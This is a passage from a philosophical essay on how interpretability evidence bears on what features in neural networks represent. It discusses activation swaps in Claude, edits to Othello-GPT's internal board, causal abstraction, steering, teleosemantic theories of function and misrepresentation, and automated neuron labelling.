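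For the swap, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", noted which features replaced the "Texas" group, and labelled them "California". Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model has an internal state that carries information about which US state is in question, and that it uses this information to find the capital. After the swap, the model also makes the mistake we would expect if the internal state wrongly represented Dallas as being in California.

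The experiment gives weaker evidence about whether the features represent Texas itself. They might amount to an instruction to answer "Austin" if the question is about a capital. Researchers could test that by making the same swap on a question about the state's largest city. But no swap of this kind could show whether the features represent Texas or the word "Texas", because the model would give the same answers either way.

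Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, but caution that the features belong to the transcoder, not the model. They grant that the check is still partly independent of the transcoder, because the original model produced the answer "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misdescribed the model, its predictions would tend to fail.

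Some of the other checks are weaker because the method holds earlier layers at their edited values, so any direct effects there must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the model's output. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route, and they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Editing the board in Othello

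Board games allow a stricter test, because the rules determine what should happen after an edit. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, flipping any line of the opponent's discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games, each given only as a list of the squares played. The model had no access to the rules or to a board, but after training its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

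Probes with a hidden layer classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, and linear probes never got below 20% on the trained one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe may itself be computing the board from the list of moves.

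The edit was a way to find out whether the model used what the probe had found. To turn a white disc black, Li and colleagues adjusted the activation vector in small steps, each of which moved the probe's output towards "black":

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of the board, $B'$ is the board with the one disc changed, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the disagreement between them, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A single edit wasn't enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still match the original board. In one example, the next layer reversed the change. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each layer up to the last.

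The researchers compared the legal moves on each edited board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, counting every wrong move and every missing one. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left its activations unchanged. In another thousand cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the model averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The model can't have memorised what to play on those boards, because its training games never contained them.

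#### Mine or yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. A linear probe for "black, white or empty" was about 75% accurate, while one for "mine, yours or empty" reached 99% by the middle layers. Here "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is.

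A disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd-numbered move or "yours" on an even-numbered one. No weighted sum of the two facts, whose disc it is and whether the move number is odd or even, gives the colour, which would explain why only nonlinear probes could read the colours well.

The simpler reading also made the model's internal state easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and removing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 in both cases without the edit.

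On any single move, changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" is the same as changing its colour, so one successful edit doesn't favour "mine" over "black" as the reading of the direction. The same direction works on odd and even moves, which is evidence for "mine", because a direction for "black" would have to reverse every turn. "Mine" is equivalent to "black on an odd move or white on an even one", which sounds as contrived as "dog or dim fox". "Mine" is the simpler description here because of how the network arranges its activations, and it would be simpler even if English had no word for it.

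#### Later board-game models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They concluded that all seven had learned the board layout and that the board features were very similar across models.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on mixtures of two games. In one variant of Othello, a player removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. The directions that represent the board in this variant and in ordinary Othello had a similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 means they point the same way. But the directions from ordinary Othello worked almost as well as the variant's own for editing the model's representation of the variant's board.

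Another mixture combined ordinary Othello with a version that scrambled the name of every square. The two sets of directions initially had a similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. Rotating the activation space raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. The model had therefore learned the same structure from two different sets of names, so it is hard to maintain that these states stand for particular tokens.

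### Content from a place in an algorithm

Both experiments rely on a simplified description of what the network is doing, such as "find the state, then find its capital". The theory of causal abstraction defines exactly when such a description is true of a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this theory in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to explain what it takes for a physical system to carry out an algorithm, and how the system's internal states get their content.

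Their main example is a puzzle with two pairs of items. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. If the first pair is two diamonds and the second is a smiling face and a frowning one, the answer is no, because only the diamonds match. A simple algorithm for this puzzle has three variables. $B_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches, $B_2$ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

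Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to values of the variables, and a translation $\omega$ from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm, such that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every change $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In other words, changing the network and translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm. In the example, $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0, so setting $B_2$ to 1 would change the answer to yes. If the match holds, a researcher who takes the corresponding state from a run with two smiling faces and inserts it into this run should also get a yes.

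Geiger and colleagues report that researchers found this algorithm in a network trained on the puzzle. No grouping of individual neurons matched the variables, but the researchers found a match after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer.

One proposal is that a vehicle inherits its content from the variable it matches. The variable $B_2$ takes two faces as input and outputs whether they have the same expression, so the part of the network that plays this role represents that the two faces have the same expression.

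The proposal assumes that the network's inputs and outputs already have content. This assumption matters a great deal for language models. If the token "Dallas" stands for the city, a state with the right role can stand for Texas; otherwise, the state may stand only for a fact about words. Causal abstraction therefore still needs another theory to solve the distality problem for the network's inputs and outputs.

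The disjunction problem also returns. Suppose a network matches the algorithm except that it treats a smile and a smirk as the same expression. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents those two faces. But the network perfectly matches a second algorithm, in which $B_2$ means "the same expression, or a smile and a smirk", and on that reading it makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues reply that the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation despite fitting slightly less well, especially if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. This reply is sensible, but it brings the proposal closer to Egan's view by making the content depend on which explanation we have reason to prefer.

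### The objection that any algorithm will fit

The definition allows us to redescribe the network's states before we match them with variables, and whether an algorithm fits depends heavily on how much redescription we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair match, then computes the final answer directly from all four items, without ever storing whether the second pair match. We can deduce whether the second pair match from the first result and the final answer, so a suitable translation makes the original algorithm fit this circuit as well. But under that translation, setting one variable in the algorithm can require changing how the circuit computes its values, instead of just overwriting one.

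Sutter and colleagues (2025), whose work Geiger and colleagues discuss, proved a much more general result. If a network solves a task, has enough room for an algorithm that solves it, and loses almost no information between layers, then some translation between the two makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. So if any translation is allowed, the network implements every algorithm for its task that it has room for. This resembles Putnam's argument about rocks but is stronger, because the match between network and algorithm includes what would happen under interventions. If states get their content from the algorithms a network implements, each state would then have far too many contents.

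Researchers could respond by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. Later layers can easily use information in a linear form, and most successful work on language models assumes this form. The Othello result offers some support for the restriction, since the apparently nonlinear board representation turned out to be linear under a better description. But small recurrent networks can store sequences nonlinearly, so a strict rule would miss some real structure. Researchers could also use a separate theory of content to decide which translations are acceptable. This would work, but causal role would no longer determine the content.

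Geiger and colleagues accept that the strange translations count as implementations, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child is using the simple algorithm, we should expect them to solve it with up and down arrows too, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. An explanation fitted only to the original examples gives no reason to expect this.

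There is some evidence that the difference matters in practice. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that variables located with linear translations helped predict how well models would do on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. Sutter and colleagues, in contrast, had great difficulty even finding the translations they had proved to exist.

This answer seems right for anyone who wants to predict a network's behaviour. Accepting it also means accepting that causal role isn't enough to fix content. Geiger and colleagues make the same point, and add that good explanations of new behaviour require some understanding of how the system learns.

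### What activates a feature and what it does

The causal requirement concerns what causes a state, but swapping states only shows their effects. The Texas study also provides some evidence about causes. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features lowered the "Texas" features, and changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt activated "California" features instead. So the "Texas" features depend on a word in the prompt. The experiments did not test whether they also depend on Texas itself, because that dependence would run through the training text, which nobody altered.

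For many features, the best description of the causes differs from the best description of the effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives the example of a feature that is strongly active on tokens such as "primary", with a score of 0.82 for how well its activity matches those tokens. Steering with it at high strength makes the model repeat "school", as if it were finishing the phrase "primary school". We would say that the feature means the word "primary" if we judged by its causes, but something like "'school' comes next" if we judged by its effects.

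The study scored features separately for how well they matched inputs and how much they affected outputs. Features rarely scored high on both, and the two kinds of high score tended to appear in different layers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes another kind of feature, which doesn't correspond to any recognisable token in the input or output. These features affect which positions in the text the model draws on, so listing the words that activate them or that they make more likely wouldn't show what they do.

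It may not be possible to describe some features by a single effect. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), the effects of changing a feature can vary with the context and may not be predictable from the passages that activate it. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), researchers selected features that were more active on task prompts than on neutral prompts and had at least a small effect on the output. Of these features, 2.7% in one layer of a model and 46% in a much later layer failed to respond within the tested range of steering strengths.

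A theorist who accepts the causal requirement can say that the "primary" feature means "primary" and that its effect on "school" is merely what the network does with this information. A theorist who puts more weight on use can say that the feature means "school" and that "primary" is merely what activates it. Steering experiments can't settle the disagreement, since both theorists agree about what steering does.

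Poetry is a harder case for the causal requirement. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the probability of the final word changed. The features therefore seem to stand for the word that will end the line, which can't have caused them because it doesn't exist yet.

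A defender of causal theories can answer that the word doesn't have to cause the feature to fire on this occasion. The feature for "green" also fires when "green" appears in ordinary text, even when it is misspelled. The feature could get its content from those cases and keep it when the model is planning, just as a person's idea of a house can come from existing houses and later be used in a plan to build one.

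The Othello edits raise a similar issue. A program generated the random games, so no physical disc ever affected the model. Researchers also edited the activations to match a board that no legal game could reach, so no legal sequence of moves could have caused the resulting state as a whole. Its parts have ordinary causes, since legal games often put a black disc on a given square. This again suggests that the causal requirement is more plausible for simple states than for combinations of them.

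### Steering and the electrode objection

Steering raises the same problem as the electrode for Fodor's second condition, which requires a symbol's other causes to depend on the right one. Suppose someone altered the early layers so that no prompt about Texas could activate the "Texas" features. A researcher could still add those features at a later layer, and the layers after that would respond as they do now. The researcher's ability to activate the features doesn't depend on whether text about Texas can activate them, so the condition fails.

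Researchers need ordinary prompts to find out what to add. For example, Lindsey and colleagues discovered the "California" features by running the Oakland prompt. But this dependence on prompts is historical, so for Fodor it doesn't count.

The reply that only actual causes count works even less well for networks than for brains, because developers run many copies of the same weights. If we apply the condition to each copy separately, a feature could satisfy it in a customer's copy but fail it in an identical copy in a laboratory. If we apply it to all the copies together, one laboratory experiment would make the feature fail it in every copy.

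A more promising defence would count only causes that reach the feature through the network's inputs. This would exclude steering and keep misleading prompts, where we do want to say that an error has occurred. But it requires distinguishing the network's normal operation from interference with it, and Fodor designed his theory to avoid relying on any such distinction.

Steering shows that the second condition, taken literally, fails for any feature researchers have steered this way, so nobody can use Fodor's theory as it stands to prove what those features represent. The features may still have content, because Fodor's conditions are only supposed to be sufficient, not necessary.

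Artificial causes also make misrepresentation too easy to demonstrate. To show that $B_2$ can misrepresent, Geiger and colleagues imagine that both faces are smiling and that someone sets $B_2$ to 0. If this counts as misrepresentation, a feature can misrepresent under almost any interpretation of its content. Even if the invented dog feature represents only the pixel pattern that is present whenever it normally fires, someone could produce an error by activating it on a blank picture. Harding's test is stricter because it starts with a mistake the system makes by itself and checks whether correcting the state improves the output.

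### Compensation and causal role

Hu and colleagues describe other cases like the Othello layer that changed the disc back. When researchers removed attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, later components partly made up for the loss, to a degree that varied with the input. Removing a component may therefore have little effect even if the network was using it.

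A large effect can also mislead. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's singing, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden change disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does.

They distinguish causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from causal role, the particular job a component performs. To identify the job, a researcher has to predict which later states will change, how they will change, and which will stay the same. The inhibition tests on "Dallas" and "capital" partly did this, since each was expected to affect one branch of the graph and leave the other unchanged.

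Combining interventions can reveal more than any one of them, as an experiment on mice shows. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of a motor area predicts what it will do. This activity quickly recovered when researchers briefly silenced one half, but when they silenced both, it didn't recover before the waiting period ended. This suggests that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one half could not have shown.

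Even a careful set of interventions usually leaves several possible explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can look at them, weigh them and pick them up without finding a difference, until we bring a magnet near them. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about an experiment that steered a model with edited descriptions of its states. They say the result is consistent with a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards some output.

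Editing Othello-GPT's internal board state can control its moves even near the end of a game, when the model may often find legal moves by a simpler route that doesn't need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the whole board, and that this becomes more common towards the end. Edits to the board still work in those late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average. Accurate edits can therefore suggest too simple a mechanism, such as the usual account given in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the model first updates its board and then uses the board to find legal moves.

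## Evidence from training history

Interventions on a trained network show what a feature does, but a feature has effects whether it fires correctly or by mistake, so its effects alone don't determine which firings are mistakes. Teleosemantic theories, which explain content by function, base this distinction on the feature's history. On these theories, a state represents what evolution, learning or training selected it to track, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing.

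### Functions and malfunctions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. On the most common account of biological function, that makes pumping the heart's function and the noise a by-product. A thing can keep a function it can no longer carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any.

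Ruth Millikan built a theory of content on this idea in 1984. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* explains it with monkeys that have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. Millikan calls the monkey that gives the call its producer and the monkeys that respond its consumers. The consumers' behaviour determines what the call means, because the call is true when that behaviour would help them survive. Running into the trees helps if there is a leopard but is pointless if a branch has swayed, so a leopard call set off by a branch would be false, even if branches set off more of these calls than leopards did.

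In his later work, Dretske kept his earlier notion of information but added that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In simple animals, learning can supply this function. Suppose a bird has an internal state that tends to occur when a fly is near. Pecking at those moments brings food, so the bird learns to peck when the state occurs. The state then has the function of indicating flies, because it came to cause pecking as a result of its connection with flies.

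Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that this leaves Dretske with a dilemma. If the state had to correlate perfectly with flies during learning, its content is clear, but real animals make mistakes while they learn. If a looser correlation is enough, the state also had one with houseflies, prey, and small, dark, moving specks. Each of these correlated with food to some degree, and learning from rewards is sensitive only to that correlation.

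Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory applies more easily to machines. As Landau and Keren describe it, functions can come from learning and design as well as evolution, provided that a state plays a stable part in the system's successes. Shea also stresses how the rest of the system uses the state, which in a network means how the later layers use it.

All these theories can keep a causal link, because selection can't favour a state for carrying information about horses unless the state carried some. But the link only has to have held often enough to explain the past successes, and it may fail today. Selection also helps with the problem of states triggered artificially, as by an electrode. Nobody steered Claude's "Texas" features while training was producing them, so steering doesn't explain why the model has them and doesn't affect what they stand for.

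### A horse direction that fires on cows

John Wentworth and Steve Petersen brought this idea to interpretability researchers in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a blog-post dialogue. They imagine a network with a direction for horses that sometimes activates on a cow at night. The network may have mistaken the cow for a horse, but a researcher looking for a direction that activates if and only if there is a horse will reject this one or call it polysemantic (having several unrelated meanings). Wentworth and Petersen conclude that researchers need to know what training optimised the direction for, as well as when it activates.

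As a hypothetical example, suppose an image classifier trains on pictures that include 1,000 of horses and 40 of cows at night, all correctly labelled. By the end of training, its horse direction fires on 950 of the horse pictures and 30 of the pictures of cows at night. The training loss for a picture is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. When the direction fires, the probability of "horse" rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and the probability of "cow" falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

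Firing on a horse cuts the loss from 2.30 to 0.22, a reduction of 2.08, and firing on a night cow raises it by the same amount. Over the whole set, firing on horses lowers the loss by about 1,976, while firing on the 30 night cows raises it by about 62. Training therefore keeps the direction because it lowers the loss on horses, despite the smaller increase on cows. This is a reason to say that the direction represents horses and misrepresents the 30 cows.

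The answer changes if we alter the night cows in the training set:

| Night cows in training | Effect of firing on them | What training favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 40, labelled "cow" | Raises the loss | Firing on horses only |
| 40, labelled "horse" by mistake | Lowers the loss | Firing on whatever the annotators called a horse |
| None | None | Firing on horses, with night cows left open |

A commenter on the post raised the last case, where no night cow ever appeared and selection therefore never acted against firing on one. The commenter adds that past selection supports firing on a new night cow as much as firing on a new horse, since both are side effects of having fired usefully on other animals. A defender can reply that all the past benefit came from firing on horses and none from firing on night cows, so "horse" is the better explanation. But every one of those horses was also a "horse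 or night cow" and an "animal with a horse's outline". Selection can't distinguish between properties that always occurred together while it was operating. The same problem applies to a dog detector whose training never included a perfect lookalike.

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries about determinate content as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. Their view is fair for a lookalike that nobody will ever encounter, but less satisfying for night cows, because the classifier may well be shown one and its owner will want to know whether the result is an error.

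Selection handles the pixel pattern better than any of the probability measures did. The hypothetical dog feature fired on 114 pictures, all of which contained the pattern. Suppose these had been correctly labelled training pictures. Firing would have lowered the loss on the 90 dogs and raised it on the other 24. The pattern can't explain this difference, because it was present in all 114 pictures, but the presence of a dog can. However, the label "dog" explains it equally well, because training favours whatever the loss depends on, and here the loss depends on the labels. If the annotators had labelled a wolf as a dog, firing on that wolf would have lowered the loss too.

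### Error as bad prediction

Another commenter rejected the appeal to history and argued that mistaking a cow for a horse means making bad predictions about it. Someone who is sure that a torch will reveal a horse is wrong if it reveals a cow. But if they thought brown fur and black-and-white patches were equally likely, their state meant "horse or cow at night" and was accurate. The commenter also wants perceptions of stars and comets to count as right or wrong even if telling them apart never affected anyone's survival.

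The image classifier labels a single still picture and makes no such prediction, so on this view its horse direction can't be mistaken about the cow, whatever the training labels were. On the history view, the direction is mistaken if the training set included correctly labelled pictures of cows at night.

The commenter's proposal is better suited to a model that predicts the next frame of a video. Suppose half of the dark shapes in its training videos turn out to be horses when a light comes on. The average loss is about 2.31 if the model predicts "horse" with probability 0.99, and 0.69 if it does so with probability 0.5. Training would therefore push the model towards even odds, and both views would then support "horse or cow" as the content of its state. They tend to agree here because training selected the state for making good predictions.

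Buckner has developed the prediction view into a theory on which a state's content is whatever the state would indicate better if learning from prediction errors changed it. An animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When there is no quacking, it may come to rely more on sound and less on shape. Such changes would make its state better at indicating ducks rather than decoys, so on this theory the state already means "duck". The animal can learn this way without being told that the decoy isn't a duck, because it only compares the sensory signals it expected with those it received.

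This explains how predictions can fail without assuming that the system already has a finished concept of a duck. But the theory doesn't fit our image classifier, because Buckner excludes learning from correct answers provided by an outside source. Language models do learn by comparing a predicted token with the actual next one. But a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so we would have to ask how further training would change them, and that depends on what developers decide to train on. If they continued with text prediction, a "duck" feature would presumably become better at indicating whatever helps to predict text, which might be ducks or what people write about ducks.

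The commenter who raised the case of the missing night cows suggested looking at future selection instead. If the night cow leads to a correction and the direction stops firing on such cows, the direction was malfunctioning. Otherwise it was a working detector of horses and night cows. This settles the case that past selection left open, but it would make what the direction represents today depend on whether somebody happens to retrain the network next year.

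### Text prediction and fine-tuning

For language models, the question becomes what the training score depends on. In pre-training, the long first stage, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next. Nothing in this formula refers to truth. If a passage continues "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that token is only 0.11. A model that put 0.9 on "Canberra" would be right about Australia and would do much worse. Petersen makes this objection in the dialogue with Wentworth. We may call a false output a hallucination, but "by its own lights" the model has predicted the text well.

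The objection is strong for the model's output but weaker for its internal states, because parts of a system can have functions of their own, as a heart valve does. To predict what a liar will write, a model might use one state to represent how things are and another to represent what the liar wants people to believe. The state representing how things are could be correct even when the output was false. An opponent can reply that this state survived training only because it helped to predict words, and that a state tracking what people generally write could have done the same.

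Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, but argue that it can also acquire "ultimate" functions, which involve the world. Their clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, following instructions that typically include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. When a prompt is a factual question with a single true answer, internal states that carry information about the relevant facts help produce highly ranked answers, so training tends to keep them. If such a state leads to a false answer, it has failed to do what training selected it for.

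A model can represent something without being very accurate about it. An animal that often mistakes a rustle for a predator can still represent predators, because a false alarm harms it much less than missing a real predator. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a chatbot can likewise have representations even if it sometimes hallucinates.

But the rankings come from people. If raters are wrong about five of every 100 factual questions, a state that tracks the truth will support the winning answer 95 times, while a state that tracks the raters' beliefs will support it all 100 times. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that after pre-training, features represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu similarly argues that a model's selection history is connected to the world through the raters.

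Coelho Mollo and Millière could point out that the raters are instructed to reward true answers, so the five wrong rankings are errors in the training process. That seems a reasonable description of what the developers want, but it doesn't change which states the process favours, and a theory that explains content by selection has to go by what the process favours. If the developers' intentions determine the content instead, the model's content depends on human intentions that already have content.

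The objection is weaker when the score doesn't come from anyone's opinion. If training rewards a robot for picking up a cup, the robot fails when it drops the cup, whatever the engineers think. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer robot models of this kind in their blog post.

#### Where prediction may be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pre-training can select for states that track the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model with limited capacity can predict text more efficiently by inferring the situation behind a passage than by memorising every wording. For example, Othello-GPT could learn which moves are legal by tracking the board, and its board directions presumably lasted because they improved its predictions.

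The claim is rightly limited to domains with strict rules. Every transcript that Othello-GPT trained on was a list of legal moves. If one transcript in ten had come from careless players who often put discs on illegal squares, a model would need to track the carelessness as well as the board to predict those transcripts well. Ordinary text is much more like these mixed transcripts than the all-legal ones.

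On one account, even a prompt may create a temporary function. If a user gives several examples of colour names with their red, green and blue values, the model may adapt its activations to the task without changing its weights. This is the weakest part of the account, because it isn't clear that any selection has taken place. A prompt can specify what counts as a correct answer, but nothing is retained or discarded depending on whether earlier answers succeeded.

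### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a person. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks as the person would, but it has no ancestors and has learned nothing. If content depends on history, then its brain states represent nothing. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), call this lack of content "an arguably bad result".

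Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a new model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. In their view, its states represent nothing, because no process has made some of its outputs successes and others failures. They think even a little training would begin to give those states functions. Landau and Keren report that Shea gives a similar answer about Swampman, an imagined physical duplicate of a person formed by chance, who starts to acquire content by interacting with things and learning from the results.

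In a second case, a model is only pre-trained but by coincidence ends up with the same weights as a chatbot that was also fine-tuned. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the pre-trained model's states have only the content that text prediction can supply. Two models with identical weights could therefore have features with different contents, and no probe or intervention would reveal the difference.

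This is tolerable to some extent, because such coincidences don't happen. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so random weights would almost certainly not match a trained model's. Copying a trained model to another machine isn't a problem either. The copy has its weights because training selected them in the original, much as a newborn's heart has its function because of earlier hearts.

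Still, the cases show what role history plays in the theory. Suppose a duplicate of our video model arose by chance, without training. It would have the same prediction error as the original when the light came on and revealed a cow. On the prediction view it could be wrong immediately, whereas on the history view it could not be wrong until it had learned something. Most people's intuition about Swampman probably favours the prediction view, though intuitions about such a strange case may be weak evidence.

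A more realistic problem arises when researchers insert an activation pattern from one model into another. When they put a Qwen2 pattern into Phi-3, the pattern had a history in Qwen2's training, but Phi-3's later layers had never learned to use it. Millikan's emphasis on consumers therefore suggests that the pattern wouldn't keep its old content in Phi-3.

### By-products of training

Some features may be like the heart's noise. The small network that Geiger and colleagues built had a unit that computed $i + j$ perfectly and had a weight of zero on the output. We can ask what training would do with such a unit. If its activation is $h_1 = u \cdot x$ and its weight on the output $o$ is $w_1$, the gradient that training uses to adjust $u$ is

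$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o}\, w_1\, x$$

This is zero whenever $w_1$ is zero. As long as the unit stays disconnected, training exerts no pressure on what it responds to, so the unit has no selected function, however well it correlates with $i + j$. It might have had one earlier if $w_1$ was once nonzero. We couldn't learn this from the final weights, but we might from copies saved earlier in training.

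The opposite problem arises when several directions perform one function together. Another commenter on the horse post observed that a network could recognise objects perfectly using components that each respond to an odd mixture of things, provided the components combine in the right way. Suppose one direction fires on horses and submarines, and another fires on submarines alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives a perfect horse detector. Training selected the pair for detecting horses, so it would be a mistake to say that the first direction misfires on submarines.

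"Selection" may also be the wrong word. Evolution acts on many variants, whereas training usually adjusts one network a little at a time. Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from helping to reduce the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal by Justin Garson that would support them. In his view, it is enough that a process retains some things and not others because of what they do, even if nothing copies itself.

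### Following features through training

Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages of training. The simplest comparison uses only the first and the last. For example, probes can decode the board state much more accurately from the trained Othello-GPT than from an untrained one, so training produced most of the information they decode. This is evidence of emergence, which means only that the feature appeared during training. A by-product of training can also emerge in this sense.

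A study of a network that learned arithmetic comes closer to selection. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network quickly memorised the training pairs but only much later began to get the others right.

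"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" takes apart a trained network and finds that it does modular addition using sines and cosines of a few frequencies. The paper then measures this mechanism at earlier checkpoints. The network finished memorising the training data after about 1,400 passes through it. The mechanism grew gradually from then until about pass 9,400. Over roughly the next 4,600 passes, the network discarded most of what it had memorised, and its test performance jumped.

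The training penalised large weights as well as wrong answers. Without such a penalty, the network kept memorising and didn't learn the general method. This is better evidence of selection than the checkpoints alone, because removing one pressure removed the mechanism it had favoured. It also suggests that the mechanism persisted partly because it worked with small weights. The study leaves little doubt about what the mechanism computes, but arithmetic has no external object behind the text, such as a dog, that could also be what the mechanism represents.

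In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues studied factual relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. They tested whether a linear function could map a model's activations for a subject to the right object. Using checkpoints of OLMo, whose training data is public, they counted how often each subject and its object had appeared together in the text the model had processed so far. Linear representations formed consistently once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about one to two thousand times, depending on the model, whether that happened early or late in training.

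The number of joint mentions predicts when this kind of representation forms, which fits the claim that pre-trained features represent which words occur together. But Coelho Mollo and Millière would also expect this, since on their view a model can learn about Poland only through text that mentions it. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would need text in which joint mentions don't match the facts, for example text where a false pairing is common and the true one is rare but easy to infer from other passages.

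Changing the training data makes such separations possible. *Social Priors* trained copies of one model on rival worlds. The copies began with the same weights, so the added texts explain why their readings along the truth direction differed. However, the direction came from the original model. The experiment shows that new training changed which statements score highly on it, but is little evidence of what the earlier training had selected it for.

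*MetaOthello* separates tokens from structure more cleanly. It mixed ordinary Othello with a scrambled version that had the same rules but different names for the squares. The directions representing the board in the two versions still matched after a rotation, so the structure of the game is the best candidate for what training favoured in both.

A researcher could run the corresponding test on horses without a language model, by training two image classifiers from the same starting weights on the same pictures, with the 40 night cows labelled "cow" for one and "horse" for the other. If the horse direction then fired on night cows only in the second classifier, its response to them would depend on whether training rewarded firing on them. A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's post proposed a related experiment, in which small models receive a noisy signal and training rewards them either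 for missing few cases or for raising few false alarms. In a model trained to miss few cases, we should expect many false alarms from a direction that stands for horses, and a researcher who knew only when it fired would probably call it polysemantic.

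## Evidence from descriptions in words

A researcher who names a direction "horse" or calls it polysemantic bases that description on another kind of evidence. Language models now usually write these descriptions, because a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have millions of entries. Some newer systems skip the dictionary and turn a whole activation vector into English.

### Labels and their scores

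The standard method dates from 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave GPT-4 the passages on which a neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, was most active, and asked for a short explanation. A model that had only this explanation then predicted the neuron's activity on each token of other text. The score was the correlation between the actual activity $f$ and the predicted activity $\hat{f}$:

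$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f, \hat{f})}{\sigma_f\, \sigma_{\hat{f}}}$$

OpenAI, where they worked, published labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

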